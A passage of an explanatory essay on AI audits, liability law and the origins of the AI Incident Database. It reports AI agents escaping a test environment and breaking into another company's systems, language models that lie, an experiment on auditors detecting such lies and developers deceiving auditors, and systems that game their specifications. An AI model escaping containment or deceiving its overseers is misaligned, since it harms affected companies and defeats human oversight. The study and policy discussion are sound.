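Better standards may still be useless to an auditor without access to the evidence. In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. An auditor who can read the weights and activations can search for harmful inputs much more efficiently, look for the causes of a failure, and retrain a copy of the model to find out what it could do without its safety training. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see the training data and the company's records. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues apply this argument to European law in *Addressing the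 Regulatory Gap* (2024). Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request data from the largest online platforms, but Hartmann and colleagues found no comparable right in the AI Act.

Companies resist giving auditors deeper access because it could expose trade secrets and personal data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used three simulated audits to measure how much an auditor gains from deeper access. In each, they trained a small neural network to act as the auditor and varied how many of the audited model's layers it could access, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how large the auditing network was.

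One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average outcomes for two groups, such as the lender's approval rates of 80% and 20%. Seeing inside the model reduced the auditor's error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. More queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points, provided the auditing network was large enough to use them. Goyal and colleagues' explanation is that the gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor needs only enough outputs to estimate it. Gender Shades worked for the same reason.

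Another task was to catch a developer who secretly ran a different application from the one the auditor submitted and returned that answer. Given one honest and one manipulated response, an auditor who saw only the yes-or-no answers would pick out the manipulated one half the time, no better than guessing. Access to the raw score and all the model's inner layers raised this to about 69% on average. Extra queries could not replace that access, because the answers alone don't distinguish a plausible false answer from a true one.

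In the last task, the auditor had to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to the models' internals, the auditor could tell a lie from an honest answer about 90% of the time. Access to one inner layer raised this to 98%, and with that layer, 100 transcripts were enough to reach 92%. Access to more layers added almost nothing for three of the four models.

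However, these auditors had trained only on lies that the models told because they were instructed to deceive. On other kinds of lie, the average for auditors with full access fell from 99% to 67%. For one kind, it fell to about chance on two of the models, and deeper access made the results worse. A real auditor wouldn't know in advance which kind of lie to look for. The AuditBench results are a similar reason for caution, since the most successful tool there needed only black-box access.

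The 2024 argument is therefore right about companies that might deceive their auditors and about finding causes, but it is weaker for audits that only measure outcomes. For those audits, regulators could get more by securing many queries and reliable information about who belongs to which group. Goyal and colleagues used very small models for the first two tasks, so their exact figures may not carry over to commercial systems.

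Auditors often get much less access than any of these experiments assumed. In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could examine seven questions agreed beforehand. They were not allowed to query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove anything non-public from their report.

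### Proposals for auditing the leading developers

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose how audits could work better at the companies with the most capable models. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of unreleased models and how it makes safety decisions. A model that passes every test can still cause harm if someone steals it or if managers ignore the results.

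Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits, which differ in how much auditors check. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and take less on trust. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all developers near the frontier and want the leading companies to reach the second soon. At the fourth, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

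Even the first level was rare in a December 2025 survey of the field. Most outside evaluators had only black-box access. Participation was voluntary, contracts were usually confidential, and companies could influence what evaluators published and when. Even with these limits, government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety issues that the developers then fixed.

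Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out these assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit if companies had to buy more of them. That is a reason to look carefully at the paper's case for private auditors over government ones. This financial interest doesn't affect the paper's description of current access, which agrees with what Goyal and colleagues found.

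### The risk of false assurance

Critics call it "audit washing" when an audit makes a bad system look trustworthy. The DNA software lends some support to this criticism. One federal court noted that a program complied with ASB 018 and counted this in favour of admitting its results. Without the standard, the judge would have had more reason to ask how often the software was wrong and for which samples. A weak audit can then be worse than none, because people rely on it instead of checking for themselves. Jin and colleagues don't show that this harmed any defendant, but defendants would find such harm hard to discover.

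The usual reply is that better standards, access and independence would solve the problem, and for standards this is convincing. Jin and colleagues want ASB 018 to specify who must do each part of the work, and to require laboratories to list the samples they intend to analyse and define acceptable performance before testing. These changes need no new science. New York could likewise make every employer declare whether it uses a hiring tool, which would end the uncertainty about who is exempt. The difficulty is political, because the organisations that have to follow a standard usually help to write it and prefer room for discretion. Jin and colleagues suggest giving a role to people with the opposite interest, such as defence lawyers.

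Independence is harder to secure. Hartmann and colleagues distinguish audits by a company's own staff, by contractors the company pays, and by outsiders with no contract. Buolamwini and Gebru had no contract with the companies they tested and could publish what they liked, but they had no right to see anything. A paid contractor may see much more but has a reason to please the client. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited. They also want a public body, like the one that oversees American accounting firms, that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

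Financial auditors have professional standards, legal backing and access to confidential records, and they still missed the frauds at Enron and Wirecard. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that conflicts of interest persisted after the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms. They also describe an "expectations gap", in which the public thinks an audit guarantees that there is no fraud while auditors promise much less. AI audits will probably have the same gap, and a published assurance level would narrow it only if readers understood it. Finance would hardly be better off without auditors, though, and the same is likely true of AI, provided that auditors state what they did not check.

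### Between one audit and the next

Even an excellent audit describes a system only as it was at the time. Developers keep changing their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. New York's law requires an audit once a year, so a hiring tool could pass in January, get a new model in February and screen applicants for most of a year before anyone had to audit it again.

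The system may also stay the same while the people who use it change, as when the lender opened a branch in a farming town. Some harms take time to develop. A person can become emotionally dependent on a chatbot over months of conversation, and an auditor who tests single answers before release will not see this, however much access she has.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit report list the assumptions behind its conclusions and expire when any of them stops being true. Automatic monitoring would watch for fast changes, and a new release or a serious incident would trigger a new review. But an incident can trigger a review only if someone notices it and tells the auditor. That didn't reliably happen with the Therac-25, and it may not happen when a sepsis alert fails to sound.

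They also checked their plan against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. The four kinds of risk that their audits would cover included all of these incidents except those with minor harm and those involving specialised systems, such as Waymo's cars, which the proposed audits leave out.

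## Was new oversight needed, or would existing law and engineering have served?

If an audit can go out of date within weeks, someone has to watch the system until the next one. Many lawyers and engineers went further and concluded that machine learning needed a new kind of oversight. Their reasoning comes down to five steps:

1. An audit checks whether a product conforms to a specification.
2. A machine-learning system has no complete specification.
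3. No set of tests can cover everything the system will meet in use.
4. Some harmful behaviour will therefore appear only in deployment.
5. Oversight must therefore continue during deployment.

Advocates rarely set the argument out this way, and they wanted different things to follow from it.

### Three proposals

Scherer (2016) argued in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* that courts usually make people pay for harm they could reasonably have foreseen, but a learning system may find a solution that its designers never considered. For example, C-Path, a program that learned to predict how long breast cancer patients would live, found useful signs in the tissue around the tumour, where pathologists had seldom looked. Scherer proposed an agency to certify AI systems. Makers of certified systems would pay only for harm caused by negligence, while makers of uncertified ones would pay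 even if they had been careful.

Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, proposed barring companies from selling certain complex and dangerous algorithms until a federal agency had found them safe and effective for their intended use. A program that recommends films would need no approval, whereas a self-driving car would have to pass trials before release, as Tutt had suggested in a shorter version of the proposal in 2016. Tutt argued that complex algorithms fail in ways that are hard to predict because their behavior is "probabilistic and emergent by design". One example was IBM's Watson, which answered "Toronto" to a quiz-show clue about US cities, an error for which its engineers could offer only probable explanations.

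A popular version of the argument accompanied the launch of the AI Incident Database in November 2020. Sean McGregor, who led its development, argued in TechTalks' *The AI Incident Database wants to improve the safety of machine learning* that the database was needed because nobody can completely describe or exhaustively test a modern machine-learning system, whereas people usually understand how traditional software behaves. A machine-learning system's behaviour can also change as the data change. Because such systems now also work in unstructured surroundings, McGregor considered malfunctions "more likely, more complicated, and more dangerous".

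### How well the premises hold

Premise 1, that audits check conformance, matches the IEEE definition but leaves out some useful audits. Buolamwini and Gebru audited Microsoft and IBM systems without a specification from either company, using only photographs for which they knew the correct answers. If audits check only conformance, there is also reason to monitor hand-written programs in use, since a program can conform perfectly to a bad requirement.

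Premise 2 is true of detailed requirements, because nobody can say what each weight should be, but it is overstated for whole systems. "The car must brake for a person anywhere on the road" is a clear requirement, however the car recognises people. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes a more practical gap: a law may demand a fairness assessment without specifying a method or a benchmark. The paper proposes that standards bodies supply the test procedures and independent auditors certify the results. That would help with a loan model, which has one task. Premise 2 is strongest for general-purpose language models, where the proposal would help less because users choose the tasks.

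Premise 3, that tests cannot cover everything, is the best supported of the four, but it doesn't separate machine learning from other software as sharply as McGregor suggests. Nobody can exhaustively test an ordinary program with 36 conditions either, though its auditor has more evidence besides the tests. McGregor's point about changing data also needs qualifying, since a locked model gives the same answers as before, though they may suit new users less well. Showing that machine learning is more likely to malfunction would require failure rates for both kinds of software, and McGregor offered none.

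Premise 4 is true if it means that some harmful behaviour will escape every earlier check. But many of the best-known failures could have been caught before deployment. A reviewer could have questioned Uber's one-second braking delay before the car was driven, and any hospital could have compared Epic's sepsis alerts with its own past cases. Harm can also come before deployment. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, so oversight that began only at release would have come too late to prevent it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with AI agents have widened the debate to include harm during testing.

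If premise 4 holds, oversight must continue, but that doesn't make such oversight new. Zietsman points out that rules for nuclear plants and other critical equipment require a safety case to remain valid for the whole life of the system and specify events that trigger a new review. Aviation has a similar rule for the tools used to build and check software. If an engineer moves an approved tool to a different environment, the applicant has to show that the new environment is equivalent or get the tool approved again. Regulators knew how to do this long before they dealt with neural networks, but they had not required it for hiring software or for most models used in hospitals.

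### The sceptics' case

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that a company can account for its decisions without publishing its code. Suppose loan applicants fear that a lender changes its model for people it dislikes. Before taking applications, the lender can publish a cryptographic commitment to the model, which keeps the model secret but makes any later change detectable. When it refuses someone, it also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the committed model gave that answer for that application and reveals nothing else about the model.

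This would catch a developer who secretly ran a different application from the one the auditor submitted, as the dishonest developer did in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues. It would not show that the sealed model was any good, so the 10-point penalty for southerners could go undetected. Kroll and colleagues therefore also wanted designers to decide in advance which properties a system must have, and to build it so that they can prove it has them. For large neural networks, such proofs take far more computing than the decision itself.

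In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), Kroll argued against the idea that some systems are beyond understanding. Somebody chose the purpose and data of every deployed system and decided that it was fit for use, and an investigator can ask that person for reasons. On this view, companies often keep systems opaque because it suits them, and regulators who accept inscrutability as unavoidable fail to hold them accountable. The Uber investigation supports Kroll, since the NTSB identified the important decisions without interpreting any weights. The argument is weaker for emergent misalignment. Asking engineers why they had trained a model on insecure code would not have revealed that the model would give malicious answers about other subjects.

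Raji, Kumar and colleagues objected more bluntly in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that many AI products don't work. They sorted failures into four groups: impossible tasks, such as judging criminality from a face; faults in design and engineering; failures after release; and false claims about what a product can do. They argued that debates about AI ethics tend to assume that the product works. A buyer of a product that doesn't work can already turn to the law on misleading advertising, warranties or defective goods, without any new theory of machine learning. Epic's model fits this account well. But Raji and colleagues drew many of their cases from a public collection of AI failures, so even their argument for existing remedies depended on someone having recorded those failures.

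In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take time to change how they work. They expect people to be slowest to trust it where mistakes do the most harm, which gives each industry's regulators time to adapt. They oppose policies that would confine powerful models to a few licensed companies, because that would concentrate power and leave fewer people able to build defences. They favour resilience, which includes gathering evidence on how people use AI and how it fails. Their argument is a good reason to strengthen agencies that already know their industries. It is less reassuring about AI agents, which have already broken into another company's systems while regulators were still deciding which rules applied.

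Safety engineers offer the most practical alternative. Roel Dobbe, in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies Nancy Leveson's work to AI and treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its operators and managers. One of Leveson's methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts from the accidents people want to prevent. The analyst then takes each command that could contribute to one and considers four ways it could be unsafe. For the braking command in Uber's car, the result might look like this:

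| The command is unsafe if the software | Example |
|---|---|
| fails to give it | the car does not brake for a person outside a crosswalk |
| gives it when braking is dangerous | the car brakes hard after a false alarm, with a truck close behind |
| gives it at the wrong time | the car waits one second before braking |
| ends it too soon or too late | the car releases the brakes because it has reclassified the person |

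None of this requires understanding the neural network. Two of the four rows describe what went wrong in Tempe, though such a table is easy to fill in after the crash. Rismani and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 people who work with machine learning about this method and an older one, failure mode and effects analysis. They concluded that both could usefully structure risk assessments, but that the industry's fast pace would make them hard to adopt. Hazard analysis also depends on someone thinking of the hazard, so it works better for a car than for a chatbot that people use for everything from homework to medical advice.

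### What bank supervisors already expected

Banks had rules for statistical models before most other industries did. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks, in guidance called SR 11-7, to document their models, have independent reviewers validate them, and monitor them in use. Lenders could apply this guidance to machine learning models without waiting for a new approach to oversight.

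One part of validation, outcomes analysis, compares a model's predictions with what happened. Suppose the lender's model predicts that 5% of approved borrowers will default, or 50 out of 1,000. Chance would typically move that number by about 7 either way. If 80 borrowers default, the gap of 30 is more than four times that size, and the validator has good reason to reject the prediction without examining the model's weights. However, this method cannot test predictions about the people the model refused.

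On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps the main ideas. Banks should still check a model's design, compare its results with actual outcomes and watch for changes in their clients or markets, as when a bank opens a branch in a farming town. They should also have experts with enough independence and standing to challenge a model and get it changed. The same principles apply to a model from an outside supplier, even if the supplier keeps the code secret. If hospitals had worked under similar expectations, more of them might have tested Epic's model before relying on it.

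The new guidance is weaker in other ways. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. It leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing, but covers other AI models. It therefore applies to a bank's repayment model but not to the language model that summarises applications for the loan officer. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents the agencies withdrew at the same time, including 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

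The Federal Reserve's older model-risk guidance had a different aim from most proposals for AI oversight. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", mainly for the bank. If a model turns away good borrowers from the south, the bank loses some profit and may never notice. The guidance shows that continuous checking of trained models is feasible, and that a regulator has to decide whom the checks should protect.

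### Paying for defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) protects people outside the company by making manufacturers pay for certain harm from defective products, including software, even if nobody was careless. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product and sells the result is also liable as a manufacturer.

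Suppose a company sells its eye-disease model for use with any camera, and the model misses a patient's disease because it works badly with hers. She has to prove that the model was defective and that the defect injured her. She can't inspect the model, but the directive gives her some help:

- If her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results for each camera.
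- If the company refuses, the court presumes that the model was defective.
- If the company complies but the evidence is too complex for her to prove her case, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes it.

The company can try to rebut these presumptions. In deciding whether the model was defective, the court must consider any ability the model had to keep learning after sale. The company can still be liable for a defect introduced by a later software update if it controlled the update.

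This addresses much of the opacity problem, since the party who can examine the model now has a reason to do so. But the company escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, including the whole period when it controlled the product. That defence is most useful for surprising failures, which worried Scherer and Tutt most. A public record of earlier failures could make it harder to use, because a company would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered a fault already on record.

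The directive also covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of personal data files. An applicant whom the lender wrongly refuses has suffered none of these. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses of its AI agent, and the directive does not cover financial losses of that kind.

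A second law would have helped with some of these cases. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive was meant to make it easier for people to prove that someone's fault in building or using an AI system had harmed them, including through discrimination. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. The Greens' Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which nobody would hesitate to blame the manufacturer. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Parts of that Act are not yet in force, and it doesn't itself entitle an injured person to compensation.

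### No exemption for AI

In April 2023, four American agencies issued a joint statement that their existing powers covered automated systems. They were the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Department of Justice, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces discrimination law at work. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". In April 2024, more agencies joined a new version, the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024).

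The joint statement created no new law, and after the change of government in January 2025 agencies began to remove the guidance around it. The EEOC removed its AI guidance on 27 January, according to K&L Gates' *The Changing Landscape of AI* (2025). The National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026) reports that the EEOC's AI pages, which had included the joint statements, were still missing in March 2026. The CFPB withdrew 67 documents in May 2025. Its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) does not list the joint statement, but it does list a 2022 circular on lenders' duty to give reasons when they use a complex algorithm to refuse credit. Lenders still have that duty because it comes from an act of Congress.

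Until April 2026, only the explanations had been removed. That month, the CFPB changed the rules themselves. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the agency will no longer use disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be unlawful because of its effects on a group, whatever the lender intended, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date.

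That matters more for the lender than anything in the joint statement. Under the old rule, a regulator could have started from the two groups' approval rates, 80% and 20%, and asked the lender to justify the postcode penalty. Intentional discrimination is still illegal, but a trained model can produce unequal results that nobody intended, as the lender's did by favouring group A.

Employment law has changed less. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act still covers hiring practices with unequal effects, and California and Illinois now apply the same principle to AI tools in their own laws, while Texas requires proof of intent. Existing law can also apply to the companies that make the software. Derek Mobley, who applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform, is suing the company for discrimination based on race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal court conditionally allowed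 the age claims to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Workday has disclosed that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software. The court has not decided whether the tool discriminated.

AI was never exempt from existing law, but people can rely on that law only while somebody enforces it. A later government could weaken a new agency too, so the need for enforcement doesn't settle the case for creating one.

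### Several remedies for one argument

The four premises lead to the conclusion that somebody must keep watching. They leave open who should do it and what powers that person should have. Epic's first sepsis model shows how much the choice matters:

| Remedy | How it might have helped | Where it could have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing of developers | the government could have barred a careless company from selling such models | a competent company can still sell a poor model |
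| Approval before release | Epic would have had to prove the model's accuracy at new hospitals | results at those hospitals might not hold at others |
| Continuous monitoring | each hospital would have compared alerts with later diagnoses | small hospitals might lack the staff or see too few cases |
| Liability | the risk of lawsuits would have given Epic a reason to test more | patients rarely know that an alert should have sounded |
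| Incident reporting | reports from many hospitals might have revealed a pattern | doctors might not recognise a missing alert as a failure |

Premise 3 can support opposite policies. If tests cannot predict how a system will behave, Tutt would keep dangerous systems off the market until their makers prove them safe. Someone else could reply that no trial before release can provide that proof, so regulators should allow a limited release and monitor it closely. The choice depends on facts outside the argument, mainly how bad the first failure could be and whether anyone could undo it. Requiring approval before release makes sense for flight controls because nobody can undo a plane crash, but it would be excessive for most loan models because a lender can reopen a wrongly refused application.

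The remedies also differ in who would carry them out. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable AI projects and could withdraw those licences (Brookings, *The three challenges of AI regulation*). In 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, he suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments have the technical knowledge to write detailed rules. They propose that governments set the required outcomes and make AI companies buy oversight from licensed private regulators. This could bring in expertise quickly, but a private regulator that depends on its customers would, like a paid auditor, have a reason to please them.

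*Regulating Black-Box Medicine* (Price, 2017) suggested that companies disclose more about their medical algorithms so that hospitals, doctors and insurers could evaluate them alongside the FDA. The Michigan study of Epic's model was one such evaluation, but it came after hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model.

All of these except liability belong to what Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, calls risk regulation, which is meant to reduce harm across a whole population. Kaminski warns that it tends to be based on the assumption that people will use the technology anyway, and that it handles harms poorly when they are hard to count. It also usually doesn't compensate the person harmed, so even good monitoring or reporting would leave a need for liability law.

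Monitoring and incident reporting are easy to confuse because both happen while a system is in use. Companies usually do their own monitoring, which works best for failures that somebody has already learned to measure. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Incident reporting can pick up failures that nobody thought to measure, and it lets one company learn from another's mistakes. Reports alone cannot stop a release or compensate a patient, so a regulator, a court or the company still has to act on them.

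## Why did people begin to record AI incidents?

In 2020, a company had few ways to learn from another company's AI failures. McGregor (2020) argued in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* that developers were repeating the same mistakes because nobody kept a shared record of them. Even well-meaning developers fail to imagine everything that can go wrong once people use their product. Somebody designing a video service for children had to rely on memory and old news stories, with nothing like the decades of accident reports that aircraft designers could search.

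McGregor gives no example of one company repeating another's mistake, but Amazon's case is close to one. Six months after *Gender Shades* reported high error rates for darker-skinned women in three competitors' services, Amazon's service still had the same fault. A shared record helps developers who don't know about a problem, but Amazon could easily have known about this one without it.

### From private lists to a public database

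Several people had already begun to collect AI failures on their own, including Catherine Olsson, formerly of Google Brain; Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville; Patrick Hall, who worked at a law firm; and Charlie Pownall, who worked in reputation management. Other lists had narrower aims. "Awful AI" drew attention to misuses of AI, and another list gathered systems that had "gamed" their specifications by meeting the stated goal in a way nobody intended.

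McGregor found such lists hard to use. A developer had to page through links in a Google document or on the programming site GitHub, looking for a product like her own, and each list reflected one person's view of AI failures.

Others wanted an official body. In 2016 Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a National Algorithm Safety Board, modelled on the NTSB. It would investigate algorithmic failures and inform the public about them, according to *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars*, a Quartz article on a lecture he gave in 2017. In his slides for that lecture, *Algorithmic Accountability* (2017), he asked how independent the board should be and whether it could subpoena evidence. By 2019, GeekWire reported, he accepted that the board might not work exactly like the NTSB and could instead be a team of experts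 who join other agencies' investigations. He also wanted "a flight data recorder for every algorithm" so that investigators would have evidence to examine.

A government has to set up a board like that. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report that Brundage led six years before the proposals on auditing, asks companies to share their incidents voluntarily and explains why they seldom do. The company that shares an incident bears the downsides, while everyone else benefits.

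Suppose ten lenders use similar models and one of them finds the postcode penalty in its own model. If it publishes the finding, it loses $1 million in business and legal fees, while each of the other nine saves $200,000 by fixing the fault early. The ten lenders gain $800,000 overall, but the one that published bears the entire loss, so it will probably keep quiet. The report proposes letting companies share incidents anonymously through a neutral third party that signs a non-disclosure agreement.

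McGregor's project used failures that were already public, so it did not need the companies' cooperation. McGregor started work in late 2018 with help from the Partnership on AI. Technology companies fund the Partnership and share its board with civil society groups. Volunteers and contractors gathered articles from the popular, trade and academic press, and the people who kept private lists contributed theirs. The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020 with more than 1,000 reports, often several about the same incident. For example, Incident 3, the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX 8, had 18 reports.

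The database includes the Boeing crashes, which is surprising because its founder justified it by the difficulty of testing machine learning, and the flight-control software involved was conventional code. Their inclusion suggests a broader case for a shared record, since people can learn from any failure that a system's designers didn't foresee, whether or not a trained model caused it.

The Partnership's members often disagreed, which affected the database's design. In 2018 a working group discussed endorsing a Google competition to reduce bias in image classifiers, but gave up because members could not agree on whether anyone should be improving computer vision for use on people. The database therefore collected other people's accounts of each incident and left the analysis to outside groups, who could add their own categories.

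### Who was meant to use it

McGregor described four kinds of user and gave each an example from the collection:

| User | Past incident | What the user should do |
|---|---|---|
| Product manager planning a recommendation system for children | YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate videos | add requirements for the technology, the marketing and the moderation of content |
| Risk officer at a social network about to launch automatic translation | software translated "good morning" as "attack them", which led to the user's arrest | label the text as a machine translation, since nobody can fully prevent such errors |
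| Engineer building a self-driving car | a system in China accused a woman of jaywalking after it recognised her picture on the side of a bus | include pictures of people in the safety tests |
| Researcher studying AI in policing | 14 incidents matched a search for "policing" | cite the incidents and track how their number changes |

The product manager and the engineer would use the database to fill gaps in a specification. If a lender's product manager read that another company's model had penalised people for their postcode, she could add a rule against it, which the auditor could then check. This would add requirements that people overlooked the first time, though the trained model's specification would still be incomplete.

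An incident database is useful only if people search it for the right thing. An engineer who types "self-driving car" may not find a story about a jaywalking camera, even though its lesson applies to her product. A researcher who finds 14 incidents involving police software can't calculate an incident rate from that count alone. A higher count the next year could mean that the software made more mistakes, more police forces used it or more reporters wrote about it.

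McGregor also expected the records to help people win arguments. An employee who worries about a product can send her manager a link to a similar failure. The company can then hardly claim that nobody knew. Before the launch, large accounting firms, consultancies, law firms, research institutes and academics asked to collaborate on the project. That list includes no companies that make AI products, though such companies employ most of the people in the table.

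### The model from aviation

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the NTSB investigates and publishes its findings. Anyone can search its records by aircraft, weather, location or phase of flight and read the full account. McGregor wanted AI developers to have something similar.

Aviation also records events that hurt nobody. An accident involves a death or substantial damage, while an incident only makes an accident much more likely. A small cockpit fire that the crew puts out at once is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns them.

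A crash in 1974 showed why the harmless events matter. On 1 December, TWA Flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, near Washington. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's safety newsletter *CALLBACK*. The crew told their employer, United Airlines, which warned its own pilots. But United had no way to pass the warning to TWA, according to a NASA account quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness*.

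The FAA then asked NASA to run a national reporting system, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System began operating on 15 April 1976. Anyone in American aviation can use it to report a problem in confidence. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains that the designers wanted a system people would trust. A pilot risks less by admitting a mistake to NASA than to the FAA, because NASA does not license pilots or fine airlines.

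The AI Incident Database copied aviation's searchable archive but not its confidential reports. The United crew told their employer, not a newspaper, so a database of press reports would probably have had no warning about that mountain until after the TWA crash.

### How much reporting did for air safety

McGregor supported the comparison with aviation by citing a figure from a blog post, which said that deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970. In the paper, McGregor attributed the fall to better safety systems and training, and credited the study of past failures with part of air travel's safety. *When AI Systems Fail*, Partnership on AI's launch announcement, made the much stronger claim that the same progress resulted from "incident-motivated improvements".

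Part of the fall may come from the choice of measure. Barnett (2019), in *Airline Safety*, calls deaths per passenger mile "a troubled statistic". If flights get longer, it goes down even when each flight is as dangerous as before. Barnett, who works at MIT, prefers to count deaths per passenger carried. Gallagher (2024), an insurance broker, lists the worldwide results from a study by Barnett and Jan Reig Torra:

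| Years | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

On this measure, flying still became about 39 times safer, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from reporting. The risk fell by about 7% a year throughout, with no obvious change after 1976. An American reporting system might not visibly affect worldwide figures anyway, and aircraft, navigation and training all improved over the same decades.

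Werfelman (2024) writes that a single crash, Flight 514, prompted calls for confidential reporting, terrain warning systems and changes to air traffic control communications. If fewer airliners hit mountains afterwards, all three may have contributed. Their effects are also hard to separate, because people asked for the warning systems after learning what had happened to Flight 514. Reporting and investigation very probably made flying safer, but neither the 81-fold nor the 39-fold figure measures their effect.

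### Where AI differs from aviation

McGregor acknowledged from the start that aviation accidents happen in one well-defined setting, while people use AI in every setting. The lesson of the United near miss applied directly to any crew on the same approach to Dulles. It is much harder to find a common lesson in a chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide and a deepfake that got past a bank's identity check. Products built on the same language model are more comparable to aviation, because a fault in the model may appear in all of them.

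The NTSB also has legal powers to obtain evidence. The Uber crash in Tempe was one of the examples in the Partnership's announcement. Journalists first reported that a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. The NTSB's investigators later found the braking delay and the discarded tracking history, so engineers could check their own software for both. The editors of an incident database can't demand a company's logs, so they have such detail only when someone else has published it.

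*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compared incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and found that eight had reporting systems beyond independent databases. Independent AI databases often lack the details that developers need to learn from a failure, and industry and government have given them little support. Most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society.

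Aviation, by contrast, collects information from many people who see different parts of the same problem. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for groups such as pilots, flight attendants, technicians and air traffic controllers. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which one group of air traffic employees supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% from other sources.

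Wei and Heim observe that few reporting systems both help an industry learn and hold companies responsible, because the threat of a fine discourages honest reports. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes.

McGregor (2026) similarly argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that companies are reluctant to share because an honest account of what went wrong could help an injured person win a lawsuit. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand other lawsuits pending the outcome. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would each collect and share incidents, but concedes that this has not happened as planned. McGregor now advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability.

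That advice is realistic and may make some products safer. But United did much the same in 1974, when it warned only its own pilots. Other developers would learn nothing from such records, and an injured customer might lose evidence she needs.

### The model from computer security

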